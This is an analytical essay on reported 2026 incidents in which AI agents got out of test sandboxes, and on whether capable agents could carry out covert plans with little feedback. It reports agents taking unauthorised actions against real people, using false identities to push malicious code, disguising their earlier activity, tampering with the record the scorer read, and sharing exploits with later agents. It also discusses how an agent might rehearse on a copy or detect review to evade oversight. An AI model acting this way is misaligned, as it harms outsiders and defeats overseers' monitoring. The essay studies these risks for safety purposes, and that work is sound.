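The clearest case of an agent learning that somebody was suspicious is AISI's, from late July. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

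In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Somebody challenged the code in public, where the agent could read the objection. The agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity. It used this detection feedback, unlike the OpenAI agent that mistook its expulsion for a busy server. The attempt still failed because the maintainer refused the code.

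AISI detected the agent separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The data was leaving because of a step the agent had taken to get around a restriction. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The unauthorised actions had begun three days before the alert, and AISI says real-time monitoring of the test could have caught them sooner.

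The agent could learn from the project's page only what the people there thought, not whether AISI's security team had noticed. When several groups might discover a plan, an agent needs feedback about whether each one has detected it, because an agent with good information about one group can still be badly wrong about another.

One agent also left messages for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Something similar had happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left. In both cases the environment served as memory that persisted after a run ended.

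AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Some runs had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The faults don't fully explain this behavior, since agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

### Hiding from a scorer, or from people

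At least a fifth of the OpenAI agents whose records METR studied showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, or around half under looser criteria. About 7% succeeded in altering parts of the record, though METR saw only small, obvious test edits. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a record, they were trying to fool the automated scorer.

The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. The clearest examples of hiding from people were the misleading descriptions they attached to malicious material sent to Hugging Face. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read it. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

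This weakens the case for calling the incident a covert plan. Tampering with the record the scorer was supposed to read does count as attempted covert action, because a scorer is part of how developers oversee a model, but most of the other activity was unauthorised and barely concealed. A scorer is also much easier to outwit than a person, because it follows fixed rules, while a person can become suspicious or set a trap partway through. Even so, hundreds of agents failed to learn the scorer's rules. Learning what a security team knows would presumably be harder, because a team can change what it does in response. The incident shows how agents behave without outcome feedback, but it gives little direct evidence of how they would manage without detection feedback.

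The agent in AISI's case deceived outsiders, but none of these incidents has produced clear evidence of an agent carrying out a long plan specifically to deceive its overseers.

The OpenAI agents did not report one another either. METR's search found between three and six that considered telling a human, but none that did. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, at least one would almost certainly have done so. The lack of reports suggests that the chance was below about 0.25% per agent, though this estimate is rough because copies of one model don't make independent choices. The chance was low partly because the agents saw no easy way to contact anyone, so a simple reporting channel might raise it. Still, adding more agents to a plan doesn't seem to have created the risk of betrayal that it would among people.

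### Missing safeguards and faulty tests

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users. OpenAI later found that its standard instructions and scaffold could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

These are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from a commercial product. But they concern inclination and filters, not ability, so the incidents are still evidence of what the models can do without restraints. Similarly, the impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked beyond their sandboxes, but not how they got out.

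The three cases also differ in how the agents got access. Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, AISI's agents were given one deliberately, and OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws in the shared service to reach the internet. Only OpenAI's case therefore shows agents getting around a restriction to increase their own feedback. This took them about a day after the tests restarted, on a service that OpenAI had just rebuilt and tightened.

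### AI agents as readers

The METR and Redwood researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the material. METR reports that the model overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

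Some findings depend much less than others on how people interpret the transcripts. OpenAI knows when its scorer runs and what it checks, so identifying the gap in the agents' feedback doesn't require interpreting a transcript. The message count comes from the board itself. To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR traced 100 random messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

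The agents' motives are less certain, and so is the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people. METR worries that its AI readers described the agents' deception too charitably. In one case, a reader did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious material under a false description. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the concern.

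## How little would a much more capable system need to see?

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents worked for days under a false belief about how a test would score them, and a single score would have corrected it. A cleverer agent might have managed without the score by reasoning that people who build their own version of a test often leave out parts of the original, and submitting its answer in case OpenAI had. If future systems can replace most observation with such reasoning, limiting what an agent can see will provide less protection with each new generation of models.

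### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument for that possibility is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as on ours. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, and each change provides one bit. After about a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits form a grid. The stars then stop changing, and people have ten years to think before the next grid arrives.

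Two main theories remain. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, which leads to a major revision of that theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

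Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of what he could observe. A superintelligence watching a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The laws of physics are short. Suppose, for illustration, that writing one down takes 1,000 bits.
2. Each bit of observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. In the ideal case, 1,000 bits would therefore pick out the right law.
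3. One colour frame from a cheap webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels, contains more than seven million bits.
4. People are therefore short of reasoning, not data, and a much better reasoner could learn far more from the same frames.

Yudkowsky accepts that the second step sets a limit, but he complains that people assume the limit must be close to what they can do themselves.

The story also contains a covert plan. The people on Earth conclude that the senders are running our universe as a simulation, persuade them to grant internet access, and take control of the senders' world before anyone there suspects. They gather a great deal of information before they act, though it takes few observations by the senders' standards. They watch the senders for a very long time, talk with them, read their physics papers and test their own designs in simulation. They also think so fast that three of the senders'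 days give them half a billion years.

### What a webcam can't pick up

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those seven million bits are irrelevant. After 2,000 frames of a falling apple, one more frame adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on produces a huge file with no information about the room.

In Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other. For two apples half a metre apart, the pull is so weak that a gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times as hard. On video, two falling apples don't appear to move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the theory. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory with a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's took even finer measurements, such as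 that of a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

titotal illustrates the essay with a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so nobody could have correctly deduced either one from the pictures.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked behind Newton's theory, while titotal asks whether the system could know general relativity well enough to use it. The difference matters for an agent that has to act, because if eight theories are equally likely and each calls for a different action, the agent needs three more bits to be sure which action is right. That is very little if the agent can make the right measurement. A better reasoner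 can shorten the list of theories and choose a more informative test, but someone still has to carry it out.

One objection to titotal's thought experiment is that no real system will have to start from an apple. Language models have been trained on accounts of Cavendish's experiment and thousands of others, and titotal agrees that a real system would be far less constrained. But their training data can't include local facts, such as the password in the earlier example, and the dispute is about how many of these a model could work out from a few clues. From one settings file, a good technician can tell which software a server runs and perhaps how careful its owner is. A much more capable system might also infer when the owner last updated the server and what else he has probably neglected. But the file contains no information about whether he looked through the server at nine last night.

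### Systems with no shortcut

An agent might be unable to make some predictions even with all the data. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their behavior with much less computation than the systems themselves perform. An AI would face the same limit as a person, because it also has to compute its predictions. Wolfram adds that such systems contain pockets where shortcuts exist, which is why science is possible.

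Predicting a chaotic system also requires data, because small errors grow, as they do in the unstable systems of the data-rate theorem. If an error doubles at every step, even a more capable predictor needs 50 more bits of precision about the starting point to predict 50 steps ahead than to describe the present with the same accuracy.

A planner doesn't have to predict everything, though. It can look for a plan whose steps have predictable results, as the technician does when she replaces a whole settings file instead of guessing what is in it. Greater intelligence probably helps more with finding such plans than with predicting chaotic systems. Wolfram's argument therefore rules out some plans, but it doesn't show that a capable agent would need one of them.

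### Learning at the speed of the world

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, and they base their argument on the pace of learning. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero became better than any person in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

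They expect the same in other fields. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how many of those can be run. They think outcomes in some areas depend so much on chance that there is little to learn. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

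*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make a technology continuous with earlier ones. A more specific difficulty is that a covert plan may have to work only once, whereas a self-driving car has to be safe over millions of journeys. The slow pace of testing also comes largely from people's caution, which an agent pursuing a harmful plan might not share. Such an agent could experiment on a live system much faster than a careful company would. But its failures would then be more likely to attract attention, so the need for secrecy would impose some of the same caution.

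The point about unwritten knowledge is stronger, because an agent can't read what nobody has recorded, such as which alerts a security team takes seriously. But a company that works largely through messages and shared documents records more of this knowledge than it may realise.

### Breaking a signature scheme

Mathematics and cryptography are the fields where an AI system can learn most without outside feedback, because it can often check its own work. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to recover a HAWK secret key. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected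 number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

Several agents worked together in a sandbox with published papers and mathematical software. One dismissed the key idea too early, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The agents could then test the whole attack by running it. The researcher guiding them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped to manage the project. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the result.

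Checking was much harder for the model's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack needs too much data for anyone to carry it out. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was right. So even in cryptography, checking is easy only if the agent can run the result or apply formal rules to it.

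The AES work also shows that a model may need outside feedback to correct a belief about itself. At first the model declined to look for an attack because it considered improvement impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up too early on such problems, it rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas, although it had received no new facts about AES.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

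Laboratory science depends much more on outside feedback. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), who said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

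In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that one reason for the difference between fields is that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to learn whether a prediction about it was right. Automated laboratories help somewhat, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

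A growing backlog doesn't prove that inference has reached its limit, because the backlog would also grow if AI made hypotheses easier to produce. The number of tests per discovery would be a more useful measure. A laboratory needs 100 tests per discovery on average if one hypothesis in 100 is right, but only five if a better model raises that to one in five. The survey results don't show whether this is happening.

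Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides some evidence for titotal's view. It finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have come in fields with plenty of well-organised data, such as structural biology, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. If reasoning could easily replace observation, good theory should have made up for scarce data more often.

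### Rehearsing on a copy

Parts of a covert plan against a computer system resemble the HAWK attack, because an agent can often try them on a copy first. In the earlier example of the 50-command birthday greeting, each command has a 95% chance of working and the owner has a 1% chance of noticing it. The technician could first build a copy of the server at home, run her commands there and correct the ones that fail. She could then run the corrected list on the real server without looking at any results.

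| Share of failures that the rehearsal removes | Chance that the surprise succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Half | 17% |
| Four in five | 37% |
| All | 61% |

With a perfect copy, her chance is better than the 52% she had when she could watch the real server at no risk. She makes her mistakes on the copy, so she never has to repeat a command where the owner might see it. Even a rehearsal that prevents four in five failures is better than watching the real server, if each look carries the same 1% risk as a command.

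But to build a good copy, she needs to know which software the server runs and how the owner has set it up. Rehearsal lets an agent gather these local facts in advance, but the agent still needs them. Its overseers may also be watching the sandbox where it rehearses.

Differences between the copy and the original can matter a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The old records used for testing included that information, but in a real hospital it would come too late to be useful.

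People are even harder to copy. A model can simulate how a security team would respond, but the team may have changed its procedures last week, or one member may be in a suspicious mood. An agent that tries an approach on the real team can't reset them afterwards. In this respect, the parts of a covert plan that depend on people resemble laboratory science, but people may also notice that they are being tested.

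The balance between the two depends on the target. A plan that stays within software, on systems few people watch, requires little knowledge of anyone's state of mind. Rehearsal covers much less of a plan that requires an employee to approve something or overlook it for months.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra, one of the three investigators who wrote the METR and Redwood Research report, thinks such a plan may soon be possible inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the July incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She is judging how serious the agents' motives and achievements were, which doesn't mean she puts the chance of a takeover above 50%.

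Her narrower forecast, made at the end of August 2026, was that leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thinks a takeover could plausibly follow. The agents might recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed over more of its work to them. In an interview, *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), she suggested that the world might never get a clearer warning.

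Much of this depends on her view that the July agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The evidence for that is mixed. The agents misunderstood the scorer for days, and people are harder to outwit than a scorer. But OpenAI's staff saw three alerts before they understood what was happening, so the agents might not have needed to be very secretive.

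The strongest disagreement comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They describe the AI safety community as treating the incidents largely as an alignment crisis that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. In their 2025 essay, they explain that they are less worried about capability than about power, which they argue people can keep from a capable system with established methods such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shutdown. In July, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and failed to follow up on its alerts, so the incident is weak evidence about what agents could do when people keep safeguards on and act on alerts.

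Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that this language misleadingly treats software as a person. His warning about motives is fair, but it doesn't affect Cotra's forecast much, because software can keep running where nobody wants it whether or not it has intentions.

Cotra's forecast could also come true without showing that intelligence replaces observation, because agents that work inside an AI company may have more feedback than almost any other agents. They can often read the company's code, run its software and see the results. An agent that had to work from a few clues would be a much better test of Yudkowsky's claim.

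### Secrets that leave a trace

Neither Yudkowsky nor titotal thinks that intelligence can infer a random fact from unrelated evidence. Yudkowsky writes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity uncorrelated with it. If a computer picks a password at random and reveals nothing about it, even the most intelligent agent possible is no better at guessing it than anyone else.

Randomness on its own protects a fact only if nothing the agent can observe contains information about that fact. A HAWK secret key is random, but anyone may see the matching public key, which contains enough information to identify the secret one. Only the amount of computation needed keeps people from working out the secret key, and a better method reduced that amount without any extra observations.

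Overseers can use such randomness. Suppose a company randomly picks one in 20 of an agent's sessions for close human review and keeps the selection secret. A plan spread over 50 sessions would then have a 7.7% chance of avoiding review altogether, however capable the agent is. The agent could still try to make its work look innocent to a reviewer, and it might learn which sessions were picked if reviewers leave traces in the files they open.

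### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could directly test how far inference reaches between these extremes by giving models part of an unfamiliar computer system and asking them to predict the rest, such as its settings, its faults and what its administrators do each week. The results would favour Yudkowsky's view if accuracy kept rising steeply as models improved, and titotal's if it levelled off while the same models kept getting better at mathematics. Laboratories could provide similar evidence by recording how many experiments they run for each confirmed discovery.

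Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can also be tested. AI systems that clearly and repeatedly beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections would count against them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* mentions another test, which Narayanan accepted in an interview. He said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special adaptation in 2025 or 2026. Agents now complete some software tasks that take people a week, but feedback is easiest to get in software. An assistant that could join an unfamiliar office and do well from the first day, before anyone had explained how things work there, would be much stronger evidence against their predictions.
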